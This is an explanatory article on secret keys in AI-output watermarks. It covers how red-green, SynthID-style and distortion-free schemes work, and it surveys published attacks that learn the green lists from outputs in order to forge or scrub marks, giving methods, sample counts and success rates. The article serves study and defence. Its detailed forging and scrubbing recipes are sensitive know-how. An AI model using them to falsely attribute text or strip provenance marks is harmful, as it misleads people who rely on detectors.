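# Secret keys in AI watermarks and how they can be reverse-engineered

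## What a watermark key does and what follows if it leaks

An AI watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text or images that only the holder of a secret value, the watermark key, can reliably find. Watermarks are meant to establish provenance, for example when a school or platform wants to know whether a particular model wrote a text. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark text from their models, and that the European Union's AI Act makes provenance a legal requirement. Using watermarks this way depends on keeping the key secret. But the key shapes every marked output, and providers release enormous numbers of them, so anyone who collects enough has some evidence about the key.

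### How a keyed watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the sampling step, the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Several tokens are plausible after "The weather today is", but nearly all the probability falls on "Obama" after "Barack". Software can embed a watermark only where the model has a choice of tokens, so computer code and memorised passages carry little of it.

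The most studied scheme comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). It uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a key and an input and returns something that looks random to anyone without the key. The same key and input always give the same output. The input is the context, the few tokens before the one the model is about to write. The output determines how the vocabulary is split into a "green" list and a "red" list, and a new context gives a new split.

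Before applying softmax, the software then adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every green token. A bonus of 2 raises the odds of a green token against a red one by a factor of about 7.4, so if "sunny" and "cold" were equally likely and only "cold" is green, the sampler now picks "cold" over "sunny" about 88% of the time. After "Barack", the same bonus changes almost nothing because "Obama" is already almost certain to come next. Other designs leave the probabilities unchanged and use the key to choose the token. In SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, a keyed function scores candidate tokens and the sampler picks one through pairwise competitions, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *MarkSec*.

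The detector is the remaining part. It needs the text and the key but not the model. At each position it recomputes the green list from the context and checks whether the next token is on it. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary and the text has T tokens, of which g are green, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which says how many standard deviations the green count lies above what chance predicts. Take 200 tokens and lists that each cover half the vocabulary. Somebody writing without knowledge of the lists will use about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. In the tests that Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran, marked texts averaged 159.5. They set the threshold at z = 4, or 129 green tokens, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, and at that threshold the detector caught 98.4% of marked texts. (Repetition can spoil the arithmetic, since a human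 who keeps using one phrase with a green ending scores the same lucky hit each time. The remedy is to count each repeated sequence once.)

Image watermarks have much the same parts. In *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish the key from the message, which is the information the mark conveys, such as an account number, and from the watermark itself, which is the signal in the picture. The key affects the output but never appears in it.

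### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that nobody can realistically keep an encryption method secret for years. Designers should therefore assume that an opponent knows everything about the system except the key. *Watermarking security part I* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) applied this principle to watermarks. Its reason, which still seems the best one, is that an undisclosed algorithm may well slow an attacker down, but nobody can rely on a delay they can't measure.

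For AI watermarks, the assumption is also close to true in practice. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said Claude's text watermark builds on SynthID-Text, a design published by Google DeepMind. Carmona and colleagues note that when a provider discloses nothing, outsiders can still identify the type of scheme from a few queries.

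Once the design is public, anyone can write and run software for the pseudorandom function and the detector, but an outsider still lacks the key. The schemes above use the same key to write and check a watermark, so anyone who can compute the green lists to check a text can also use them to forge a watermarked one.

The length of the key therefore matters. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) gives the example of T2SMark, an image watermark with a 16-bit master key. An attacker can try all 65,536 possible keys. A 128-bit key, a common modern target, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try. A long key prevents guessing, but it doesn't limit what the outputs reveal.

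### Four things an outsider might achieve

People speak of "breaking" a watermark when they mean quite different results, and the differences decide what the attacker can do next.

The most limited attack is a presence test, which tells someone without the key whether a system watermarks its output. The test doesn't reveal the green lists, so it doesn't enable spoofing, which means making content that the detector accepts as watermarked even though the system didn't produce it. It can help an attacker plan, however. Carmona and colleagues argue that someone who knows the type of watermark also knows which attack to use on it.

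Approximating the rule is far more serious. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) call this watermark stealing in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. Their attacker collects marked outputs, counts which tokens follow a given context more often than they would in unmarked text, and turns the counts into a score for how confident the attacker is that a token is green in that context. The attacker then adds a multiple of that score to the logits of a different, freely available model. The resulting text contains more green tokens than unmarked text would, so the detector accepts it as watermarked. Using a negative multiple helps with scrubbing, which is altering marked text so that the detector no longer finds the mark. Jovanović and colleagues did both with average success rates above 80%, for under $50 in queries.

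The attacker never learns the key in this process. The table can also contain many mistakes, because the detector is a statistical test with a threshold. In the example above, it requires 129 green tokens out of 200, so a forger who picks a green token two times in three will usually pass. Cayre and colleagues had made the same point about the key in older media watermarks, where a short secret seed generates the hidden patterns. They noted that a pirate who has the patterns has no reason to look for the seed, although many people take the seed to be the secret.

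How easily an outsider can get a usable approximation depends heavily on the watermark's design. Carmona and colleagues tested up to three forgery attacks on each of several schemes. Against a watermark with one fixed green list, the best attack's forgeries passed the detector every time. Against schemes whose lists depend on several preceding tokens, forgeries passed 5 to 9% of the time, compared with the detector's false positive rate of 5%. *RLSpoofer* (2026), however, reports strong spoofing across six schemes, including ones that don't change the model's token probabilities. Its attack uses reinforcement learning to train a model on only 100 pairs of human texts and watermarked paraphrases, with no access to the detector. Carmona and colleagues did not test this attack, so their low figures are best read as results for the three attacks they tried.

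An attacker who recovers the exact key can, like the provider, compute green lists for contexts they have never seen and run the real detector. A forger can then check each text before releasing it, and a scrubber can keep editing until the score falls below the threshold. A sound pseudorandom function and a long random key should prevent exact recovery, since the attacker would have to break a standard cryptographic tool such as the AES cipher. The T2SMark case shows that recovery can happen when the key is too short.

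An intruder or a dishonest employee can also steal the key from a server, since it must be present in some form wherever the model generates marked text and wherever the detector runs. The consequences are the same as those of exact recovery, but a theft is not evidence of whether the outputs leak information about the key. The defences are the usual ones for any valuable secret, though server security does nothing against someone who tries to work out the key from published outputs.

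An attacker can spoof a watermark without learning anything about the key. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) says that the literature confuses loss of the key with a different attack, in which someone makes small changes to an image until the decoder reads it as another, genuinely watermarked image. An even simpler attack works on text. Someone inserts a false or harmful sentence into a real watermarked passage, which keeps most of its green tokens.

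Carmona and colleagues consider forgery more damaging than removal because it turns the watermark into false evidence. That seems right, at least where people treat a detector's result as proof. Forgery does even more harm when the mark carries an account number, since a forged text can then incriminate a particular customer.

### Scrubbing without the key

Someone can remove a watermark by rewriting the text, without knowing or approximating the key. The watermark consists of token choices, and new tokens chosen without the key are green only at the rate expected by chance.

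A few edits aren't enough to evade detection, though, even for an attacker who knows the lists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, in which an attacker changes 200. An attacker who knows the lists can choose each replacement so that it is red and also makes the following token red. That creates up to 400 red tokens and lowers z to about 6.3, still far above the threshold of 4. An attacker who doesn't know the lists creates about 200 red tokens, which leaves z near 19.

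Carmona and colleagues rewrote whole marked texts with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, and measured how much of the detector's advantage over guessing survived. When the green list depended on several preceding tokens, 21% remained. Paraphrasing changes the contexts as well as the words, so even an unchanged token may be checked against a different list. With one fixed green list, 92% remained, since a word that is green in one place is green everywhere. Forgers copied these same fixed lists every time. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's own tests also showed that editing can weaken its mark.

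Jovanović and colleagues found that a stolen rule makes a watermark much easier to remove. On long texts marked with a scheme that many had thought resistant, an ordinary paraphraser almost never succeeded, but the same paraphraser succeeded more than 80% of the time when it had the stolen scores. Two years later, Li and colleagues also judged the quality of the scrubbed text. By that standard, methods that relied on stolen information often did worse on red-green watermarks than the best general rewriting. One of their strongest methods was a language model instructed to reword the passage and keep its meaning. Most likely, a stolen rule helps a weak paraphraser, but good rewriting is now easy enough that most scrubbers don't need to steal the rule.

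### Expert adversaries and casual users

Key secrecy matters when the adversary is an expert who knows the published design and all its settings, has statistical skill and a budget, and can query the system many times, but starts without the key. The budget need not be large. The forgers that Carmona and colleagues tested learned from 200 to 12,000 watermarked texts.

Attackers differ more in their access than in their knowledge, and their access changes what they must work out. An attacker who has only the model's outputs must count how often word patterns appear in them and compare the counts with those from other text. Jovanović and colleagues ran their main experiments in this setting, which is the hardest for the attacker. Their attacker had no detector and no unmarked text from the target model, so it used another model's writing for comparison. The target's own answers from before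 it had a watermark make a better comparison, and large collections of such answers exist for ChatGPT and Claude.

Some providers' interfaces also return probabilities for the most likely next tokens. An attacker who sees these can read the key's effect directly instead of estimating it from thousands of draws. The attack in *Pin It on Anyone* (2026), which targets watermarks that carry an account identifier, assumes access to the full probability distribution. The paper acknowledges that this idealises what real interfaces return, and that withholding the probabilities removes the information the attacker reads. It does not measure how many queries the attack would need without them.

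A forger may also have access to a detector's answers. A plain yes or no lets the forger test finished texts, but an exact score reveals much more. The forger can change one token and learn its colour from whether the score rises or falls. Jovanović and colleagues left exact scores out of their study because such scores expose the lists directly. In their original proposal, Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned that a provider with a public detector must watch for people who submit many small variants of one text. Who may query a detector is now also a matter for European regulators.

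A casual user has only a few texts and no statistical analysis of them. Most people cannot even test whether a passage carries Claude's mark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. They can still ask another chatbot to rewrite the passage, or insert a sentence into a genuine marked text, but they cannot produce new forgeries on subjects of their choice.

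### Security counted in samples

If outputs leak information about the key, an attacker can collect them to try to estimate it. Cayre and colleagues define a watermark's security level as the number of observations needed to estimate the key with enough accuracy. They took the idea from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked how much intercepted material it takes before only one key remains possible.

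In one of their examples, an image yields a string of 512 bits. The secret key is an ordered list of 64 positions in that string, and the embedder overwrites those positions with the 64 bits of a hidden message.

An attacker who knows the hidden messages can check which positions agree with each message bit. Because the true position always agrees and a wrong one agrees by chance half the time, each new image eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. Roughly one is left after nine images, so the security level is 9.

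Now suppose the attacker has the original images but not the messages. Any bit that differs between an original and its marked copy must be in a secret position. Six pairs of images reveal 63 of the 64 positions on average, but no number of pairs reveals their order. The attacker can then erase a message but can't read or write one, so partial knowledge of a key may be enough for scrubbing without being any help in spoofing.

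An attacker who has only marked images, each carrying a fresh random message, learns nothing however many they collect. But if every image carries the same message, the attacker can defeat the protection by finding the secret positions, which are the ones that never change. A text watermark that only identifies text as a particular model's output is closer to the second case, because it applies the same rule to every text.

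Spread-spectrum watermarks add faint secret patterns, called carriers, to an image. Cayre and colleagues derived a security level for these watermarks, which indicates roughly how many images an attacker needs. It equals the number of carriers multiplied by the ratio of the image's power to the watermark's. With ten carriers and a watermark at one hundredth of the image's power, that comes to 1,000 images. The attacker's squared error shrinks gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of images, so this figure is a guide to scale rather than a threshold. Doubling the watermark's power makes it easier to detect after the image has been degraded, but also halves the number of images an attacker needs.

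The count doesn't measure how hard the computation is, which Cayre and colleagues addressed separately. In the journal version, *Watermarking security: theory and practice*, they recovered the carriers with blind source separation, a standard technique for unmixing signals. The measure is still in use. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) defines a "security ratio" by the number of marked observations an estimator needs before it beats random guessing.

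The difference between observations and computation also explains why a watermark key is less secure than the key of a good cipher. An attacker on AES may have any number of encrypted messages, including encryptions of texts they chose. A few of these contain enough information, in Shannon's sense, to determine the key. But finding a 128-bit key still takes close to 2¹²⁸ trials, and more messages don't noticeably reduce that number because they show no bias that averaging could reveal.

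A green-list watermark can use AES as its pseudorandom function, which makes its key as hard to compute as an AES key. But the same context always produces the same green list, and the text must favor tokens on that list for the detector to work. Someone can therefore work out the lists by counting tokens, without recovering the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote of their own scheme that an attacker can tabulate which tokens follow which "even if the underlying key is unknown". Cryptographers have proposed undetectable watermarks to remove this weakness. No efficient observer without the key can tell the output of such a watermark from unmarked text.

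## Red-green text watermarks: learning the rule from ordinary outputs

The green-list scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 is the text watermark that attackers have studied most, and it is simple enough that one can calculate how fast it leaks. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, lists four things a provider has to choose: the function that turns the key and context into a green list, the number of preceding tokens in the context (h), the green share of the vocabulary (γ) and the bonus (δ). Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an attacker knows all four and lacks only the key.

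If ℓₖ is the logit of token k, the unmarked model picks that token with probability exp(ℓₖ) / Σ exp(ℓᵢ). With the watermark, the probability of a green token becomes

p̂ₖ = exp(ℓₖ + δ) / (Σ_green exp(ℓᵢ + δ) + Σ_red exp(ℓᵢ)).

A red token's probability has exp(ℓₖ) in the numerator and the same sum in the denominator. The bonus therefore multiplies the weight of every green token by e^δ, raising the total probability of the green tokens and lowering that of the red tokens by the same amount. The detector's z-score measures the surplus of green tokens over a whole text. An attacker can't rebuild the lists but can look for the same surplus one context at a time.

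### How many samples one choice takes

Suppose again that two words are equally likely after a certain token and only one of them is green. With δ = 2, the green word appears 88% of the time. In 20 samples of that context, it will appear about 18 times, compared with the 10 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 2.2, so the attacker gets z = 3.4. With δ = 0.5, the green word appears only 62% of the time, and the attacker needs about 190 samples to reach the same z.

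In general, n samples of such a choice give z = √n · tanh(δ/2), so the attacker needs (z / tanh(δ/2))² samples to reach a given z. For a small bonus δ, this is close to 4z²/δ², so an attacker facing half the bonus needs about four times as many samples.

A provider gains less from a small bonus than this suggests, because the detector depends on the same bias. In a text made entirely of such even choices, the detector would also need 20 tokens at δ = 2 and 190 at δ = 0.5 to reach z = 3.4. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues lowered δ from 2 to 1, their detector caught 76.7% of marked 200-token texts, down from 98.4%. The detector can still combine evidence from all the positions in a text because it has every green list, while the attacker, who lacks the lists, can only combine evidence from positions that share one.

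Colours are harder to infer from real text than from the example, because words are seldom equally likely and the counts reveal some colours much better than others. Suppose one word has a 95% probability in some context and another has 5%. If only the rare word is green, its probability rises from 5% to 28%. If only the common word is green, its probability rises from 95% to 99.3%, which an attacker looking for words that have become more frequent will hardly notice.

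If the attacker has to use another model's writing for comparison, the difference between the two models can also hide a small bonus. If the other model uses the green word 70% of the time and the watermarked text uses it 62% of the time, the word looks red. A larger bonus that raised the watermarked frequency to 88% would still stand out.

Chance alone produces a z-score of 3.4 or higher about once in 3,000 tests. Someone who tests all 50,000 tokens after a single context can therefore expect to wrongly label up to 17 of them as green, which is few enough for a forger to tolerate.

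An attacker who can choose the prompts can set up choices between equally likely words instead of waiting for them to occur. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes asking a model for a string made of two given words and noting which appears more often. According to the survey, this identifies some words as red or green, but the full lists remain hard to get.

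### Longer contexts

One defence is to use more lists, so that an attacker gets fewer samples from each. A version called Unigram ignores the context and uses one fixed list. Its secret is which of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are green, and every token in every output gives evidence about one of them. With one-token contexts there are 50,000 lists, and with four-token contexts there are about 6 × 10¹⁸.

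Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that an attacker using brute force to recover every red-green list would have to submit |V|^(1+h) tokens to a detector, where |V| is the vocabulary size and h is the number of tokens in the context. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for one-token contexts and about 3 × 10²³ for four-token ones. They thought that an attacker could recover at least some of the lists with one-token contexts, but that brute force would be useless with much longer ones.

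As an example of what an attacker might realistically collect, the study by Jovanović and colleagues used 30,000 responses of up to 800 tokens each, or at most 24 million tokens. Spread evenly, that gives up to 480 samples for each one-token context, which is plenty, but only about four samples for every trillion four-token contexts.

But some token sequences are much more common than others. If "one of the most" makes up one in 100,000 four-token sequences, it appears about 240 times in 24 million tokens. Those samples are divided among next words such as "important", "popular" and "famous", but when δ = 2 there are enough to tell whether the most common of them are green or red. Almost none of the possible contexts ever occur in anyone's writing, so their number doesn't protect the watermark.

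A forger also doesn't need to know the green list at every position. Suppose a detector uses γ = 0.5 and a threshold of z = 4, and the forger picks green tokens 88% of the time in familiar contexts and half the time elsewhere. A 200-token forgery then passes, on average, if about 38% of its contexts are familiar. A 450-token forgery needs only about 25%, because chance variation grows more slowly than the length of the text. The forger can also favour common phrases, since they are free to choose the wording.

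Longer contexts also make the watermark easier to remove by editing. If the last five tokens set the list, changing one word gives new lists to the five tokens after it, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that this creates about 2.5 more red tokens. They therefore recommended contexts of only two or three tokens for the simple scheme. Li and colleagues measured the same effect in 2026. The best general rewriter they tried, which used no stolen information, removed the mark and kept acceptable quality in 59 to 63% of texts when h = 1, and in 80% when h = 3.

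To avoid this trade-off, Kirchenbauer's group designed a rule that takes in several tokens but bases the colour on only a few. In the version known as SelfHash, the software gives every token a fixed number, called its hash. It then finds the smallest hash among the last three tokens and the candidate for the next position. The candidate's colour depends on the key, the candidate itself and the token with the smallest hash. Editing one of the other tokens usually leaves the colour unchanged, so the watermark survives edits better.

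Using the smallest hash also lets an attacker learn from partial matches. A token with a very small hash wins almost every comparison, so when it is among the last three tokens, each candidate for the next token almost always keeps the same colour, whatever the other two are. An attacker can then ignore the rest of the context and count pairs of tokens, which recur far more often than sequences of four. This makes it possible to learn the rule from a modest sample. The same feature protects SelfHash against editing, and it is hard to see how a designer could keep that protection without making the rule somewhat easier to learn.

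### The first realistic theft

Before 2024, spoofing was mostly a proof of concept. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev describe a 2023 demonstration in which Sadasivan and colleagues queried a small model and then wrote the forged text by hand. Many researchers regarded SelfHash as safe. Jovanović and colleagues set out to automate the whole attack on chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, with a detector strict enough for practical use.

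Their attacker sent the marked model 30,000 prompts taken from news articles, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices of January 2024, and gave the same prompts to the unmarked model used for comparison. The score for a token T in a given context starts from the ratio

r = p_marked(T | context) / p_comparison(T | context).

A ratio below 1 gives a score of zero. Above that, the score is proportional to the ratio, but it is capped at 1, which it reaches at r = 2, so that a few extreme counts can't dominate. The attacker discards any score based on very few occurrences.

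For three-token contexts, most scores are based on very few occurrences, so the attacker also uses partial matches. The attacker keeps separate tables for the full context, for pairs of its tokens, for single tokens and for no context at all, ignoring word order as the schemes do. If the scores for a pair look more like those for one of its tokens than the other, that token probably has the smaller hash. The final score is the full-context score plus half the score for that token. It also includes a quarter of the no-context score, because a candidate with a very small hash of its own has the same colour in every context.

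These additions made spoofing much more successful. With 30,000 queries, the average success rate on SelfHash was about 80%, and it fell below 50% when Jovanović and colleagues removed the partial matches. The results levelled off at around 10,000 queries.

A forgery counted as a success if it passed a detector set to flag one ordinary text in 1,000 and GPT-4 gave it at least 6.5 out of 10 for style, consistency and accuracy. The forgeries averaged about 450 tokens and answered prompts unrelated to the news articles. One of them, an email asking the city of Berkeley for a refund for a basketball camp "because it was boring", scored z = 9.66. The probability of an ordinary text scoring that high by chance is about 2 in 10²².

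The scrubbing tests used longer texts, of more than 1,000 tokens on average, and required the paraphrase to keep the meaning. The table gives the range of success rates across two target models and two sets of prompts.

| Scheme | What sets a token's colour, besides the key | Forgeries that pass | Marks removed by DIPPER alone | Marks removed by DIPPER with stolen scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | the token itself | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
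| Original soft scheme | the token and the one before it | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash | the token and whichever of four has the smallest hash | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Sum | the token and all three before it | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

The Sum scheme shows the trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting removal. Its colours depend on the three preceding tokens together, so partial matches reveal nothing, and it was the hardest scheme to forge. It was also the only one that the paraphrasing model DIPPER could usually scrub without help.

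Jovanović and colleagues conclude that there is no real trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting removal, because someone who has stolen the rule can both forge the watermark and remove it. This holds for schemes with short or partial contexts, which lose their resistance to paraphrasing as soon as someone learns their lists. But longer contexts made forgery harder in the researchers' own tests, so a provider who worries mainly about false attribution has a reason to prefer them.

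A positive detection can wrongly attribute harmful text to a model that refuses to write it. One target model refused every request in a set of harmful prompts. The attacker's model, Mistral-7B, refused only 4% of them, and 87% of its attempts on SelfHash produced well-written text with the target's watermark. The attacker had learned the red and green lists entirely from harmless answers.

The attacker can also add the watermark to existing text. When the stolen scores guided DIPPER's paraphrases of unmarked passages, at least 74% of the results passed as watermarked. An attacker who can submit texts to the detector can make five attempts and keep the best, which raised success on SelfHash to almost 100%.

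The study has limits. Jovanović and colleagues put the watermarks on open models themselves, and they knew of no commercial text watermark they could test at the time. Their attacker knew the context length and how the scheme combines tokens. They shaped the attack around SelfHash, which may overstate the attack's success against that scheme and understate the danger to the Sum scheme. All the schemes they attacked change the model's probabilities, so the table doesn't apply directly to distortion-free designs or to SynthID-Text. In a further experiment, spoofing also succeeded against a provider that used several keys.

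### The green list as a puzzle

Counting works poorly for words such as "the", which are so frequent in both marked and unmarked text that their counts barely reveal their colour. In *Stealing Watermarks of Large Language Models via Mixed Integer Programming*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead looked for a green list consistent with all the texts at once.

If a fixed green list covers half of a 50,000-token vocabulary and the detector requires 129 green tokens out of 200, an attacker can write what they know as a set of constraints. The attacker doesn't know any token's colour, so each token gets an unknown that is 1 for green and 0 for red. The unknowns of the tokens in a 200-token text, counting repeats, must add up to at least 129 if the text is marked and at most 128 if a human wrote it. At most half of all the unknowns can be 1.

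Suppose a marked text contains "the" 14 times, and at most 120 of its other tokens can be green, which is too few for a marked text. Then "the" must be green, even though its frequency alone doesn't show this.

Many lists will satisfy all the constraints, so the method picks the one with the lowest total weight, where each token's weight is its frequency in human text divided by its frequency in marked text. The method therefore tends to leave out tokens that people use more than the marked model does. This is a mixed-integer programme, a problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and software for solving such problems is widely available.

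The constraints are loose at first because marked texts usually have green counts well above the threshold. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the real count was more than 20 tokens above it. They added a first stage that estimates how many green tokens each text contains. It maximizes the estimated counts for the marked texts while keeping those for the human texts near the average expected by chance. In that example, this brought the estimate within five tokens of the real count. The second stage then uses these tighter figures to search for the green list.

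In the easier version of the attack, the attacker can query the detector and knows its threshold and the green share. In the harder version, the attacker has none of this and can't be sure that every text in the collection is watermarked, so the method has to allow some constraints to be violated.

The approach suits a watermark with a single green list. If the list instead depends on the previous token, the 50,000 unknowns become 2.5 billion, one for each pair of tokens. Most of these pairs never appear in any text, so a solver has no data from which to determine them. Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to a provider that switches between a few lists, by alternately guessing which list each sentence used and solving for the lists. The *Survey of Text Watermarking* judges that using more numerous and more varied green lists can still hinder this kind of attack, which is consistent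 with the growth in unknowns.

### The attacks side by side

These studies used different models, texts and standards of success, so their percentages are hard to compare. In 2026 Li and colleagues reran five stealing attacks against the same four versions of the red-green scheme, combining context lengths of one or three tokens with green shares of a quarter or a half, all at δ = 2. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B and calibrated each detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts. However, the attacks had different levels of access to the model. Two query the marked model as they run, and one of those also reads its token probabilities. The other three learn from texts collected beforehand.

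In the table, a removal counts only if the detector misses the rewritten text and an automatic judge scores the text at least 3 out of 5. DIPPER, which does not learn the watermark's rule, is included for comparison.

| Attack | Access to the marked model | Removed, h = 1 | Removed, h = 3 | Forgeries that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | collected outputs and their prompts | 60–72% | 78–83% | not tested |
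| Jovanović and colleagues | collected outputs | 41–42% | 48–53% | 0–1% |
| De-mark | live queries and token probabilities | 27–42% | 0% | 98–100% |
| Mixed-integer attack | collected outputs | 10–23% | 44–55% | not tested |
| SCTS | live queries | 20–23% | 37–46% | not tested |
| DIPPER | none | 59–63% | 80% | not applicable |

Only B4 did about as well as plain paraphrasing. It trains a model to imitate the marked system's output, without recovering any lists, and then looks for rewordings to which that model assigns low probability. B4 beat DIPPER by 13 and 3 percentage points in two of the four versions and lost by 2 and 3 points in the others, so even the best removal attack that used stolen information gained little over paraphrasing on these texts.

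The mixed-integer attack did badly with short contexts and removed more marks when h = 3, even though longer contexts give it far more to work out. The most likely reason is the fragility that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described. Each word the attack replaces also changes the lists for the next three tokens, whether or not the attacker has learned anything about them. SCTS, which also replaces single words, improved in the same way. These figures therefore reflect the watermark's sensitivity to edits more than how much of the green list the attack had found. Li and colleagues gave the mixed-integer attack only 2,000 samples and half an hour of computing time, and a longer run might have done better.

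The low removal scores for Jovanović and colleagues' method mostly don't contradict the original study. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately chose long texts, because DIPPER could already remove the watermark from most texts under 400 tokens reasonably well. Li and colleagues capped several of their rewriters at 200 or 256 tokens, and on the same Llama model DIPPER alone removed 78% of the red-green marks that the detector had caught, which left little for stolen scores to add. The stolen rule may still be useful on essays and reports of 1,000 tokens or more, where ordinary paraphrasing mostly failed in 2024, but the 2026 comparison doesn't settle that.

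In spoofing tests with one-token contexts, Jovanović and colleagues got 82 to 96% of their forgeries past a detector that flags one unmarked text in 1,000. Li and colleagues applied the same method to a detector that flags unmarked text ten times as often, and none of their forgeries passed. If their tables had held any useful information, at least a few forgeries should have passed.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, reran the method with 10,000 marked texts and got intermediate results. On the red-green scheme, 6 to 19% of its forgeries passed a detector with a 1% false positive rate. Their variant of the method, which chooses at each step which part of the context to rely on, raised the pass rate to 36 to 48% with the same texts. Carmona and colleagues also saw low rates for schemes that use several tokens of context.

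The smaller sample is not an obvious explanation, since the original results had levelled off at 10,000 queries, but text length could be one. Li's detector recognised only 56 to 80% of the genuine marked texts in the spoofing runs, which suggests that the texts were short or left the model little choice, either of which makes forgery harder. The settings may matter as well. Li and colleagues list a context of three tokens among the attack's defaults, even though half of their targets used only one token. The forgeries also read poorly, averaging about 2 out of 5 for quality, as one would expect if the attack had pushed the model strongly towards the wrong tokens.

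So the rates of over 80% are best read as what a well-tuned attack achieved on long texts from 2024 models, not as a forecast for every red-green watermark and every attacker. The exception is the fixed list, which Jovanović and colleagues forged about 80% of the time and Carmona and colleagues forged every time, so it is unsuitable wherever false attribution matters.

*De-mark*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, shows that a watermark can be vulnerable even when one attack method has low success rates against it. The paper proposes random selection probing, a way of querying the model to measure the strength of the bonus and identify the lists. This kind of probing returns to the two-word calculation. The attacker asks about the contexts that matter rather than waiting for them to turn up often enough in collected text, so a long context offers much less protection. If the model's interface returns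 token probabilities, a single answer can replace dozens of samples.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, 98 to 100% of De-mark's forgeries passed, a higher rate than for the genuine marked texts. Each run of 100 forgeries took about 20,000 token queries and 11 to 12 hours. The quality was mediocre, and only 47 to 64% of the forgeries both passed and scored at least 3 out of 5. It is unclear why the same method removed no marks with three-token contexts, even though its forgeries passed there almost every time. Li and colleagues list a one-token context among De-mark's default settings. Until someone explains the failure with three-token contexts, the evidence for De-mark is stronger for one-token contexts than for longer ones.

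## Distortion-free and undetectable watermarks: what the mathematical guarantees cover

A red-green watermark leaks information about its key because its bonus makes some words more frequent than they would otherwise be. A distortion-free watermark adds no bonus. It uses the key only to choose among the possible responses, and the probability of any single response, averaged over random keys, stays the same. Because this guarantee applies to one response at a time and a provider uses the same key for millions, it does not cover an attacker who compares many responses.

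Suppose someone flips a fair coin once in private and tells the result to everyone who asks. A person who asks once hears what could be a fresh flip, but a person who asks 20 times hears the same answer each time and can tell that the coin isn't being flipped again.

### Keyed random numbers

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed the best-known distortion-free rule. For every token i in the vocabulary, the software computes a pseudorandom number rᵢ between 0 and 1 from the key, the context and the token. If the model gives that token probability pᵢ, the software picks the token with the largest value of

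rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose "sunny" has a probability of 75% and "cold" has 25%, and their numbers are 0.6 and 0.8. Then "sunny" scores 0.6^(4/3), or about 0.51, and "cold" scores 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the software writes "sunny".

The exponent makes the odds come out right. The quantity −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time for a bus that comes at an average rate of pᵢ, and the winning token is the one whose bus arrives first. A bus that runs three times as often as its only rival arrives first three times out of four. Over all possible keys, "sunny" therefore wins 75% of the time, exactly as it would without a watermark. (People call this Gumbel sampling, after a probability distribution that appears when one writes the rule with logarithms.)

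The detector recomputes r for each token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, each token adds 1 on average. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high r, and a token chosen from two equally likely options adds 1.5 on average. After 200 such choices, the total is about 300 instead of 200, a much larger difference than the 14 or so expected from chance.

Suppose someone asks the same question 20 times, and the model is evenly split between "sunny" and "cold". The key and context don't change, so the watermark generates the same numbers and picks the same word every time. Without a watermark, that would happen about once in 500,000 tries. A red-green watermark with a bonus of 2 would pick its favoured word about 18 times out of 20, so the distortion-free watermark leaks information faster when a context repeats.

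A forger can then use the winning word in their own text. The winner can change with the probabilities. "Sunny" beats "cold" whenever ln(r_sunny)/ln(r_cold) is smaller than p_sunny/p_cold, so someone can estimate the ratio of the logarithms by varying the prompt. Longer contexts reduce repetition, as they do for red-green lists, but common phrases still repeat and so remain exposed.

### A fixed sequence of secret numbers

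In 2023 Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed a watermark whose random numbers don't depend on the preceding text. The secret key is a list of random numbers, ξ₁ to ξₙ. The first is used to choose the first token, the second to choose the second, and so on. Changing a word no longer affects the numbers used for its neighbours, and the detector can slide the text along the list until the two line up.

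One version of the scheme applies the Gumbel rule with numbers from the list. The other, inverse transform sampling, also uses a secret ordering of the vocabulary. The software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end in that order, from 0 to 1, and picks the token whose stretch contains ξ. If the order is "cold", "sunny", "warm" and the probabilities are 30%, 50% and 20%, then "sunny" covers the stretch from 0.3 to 0.8, and ξ = 0.55 selects it. A random ξ selects each token with the probability the model gave it.

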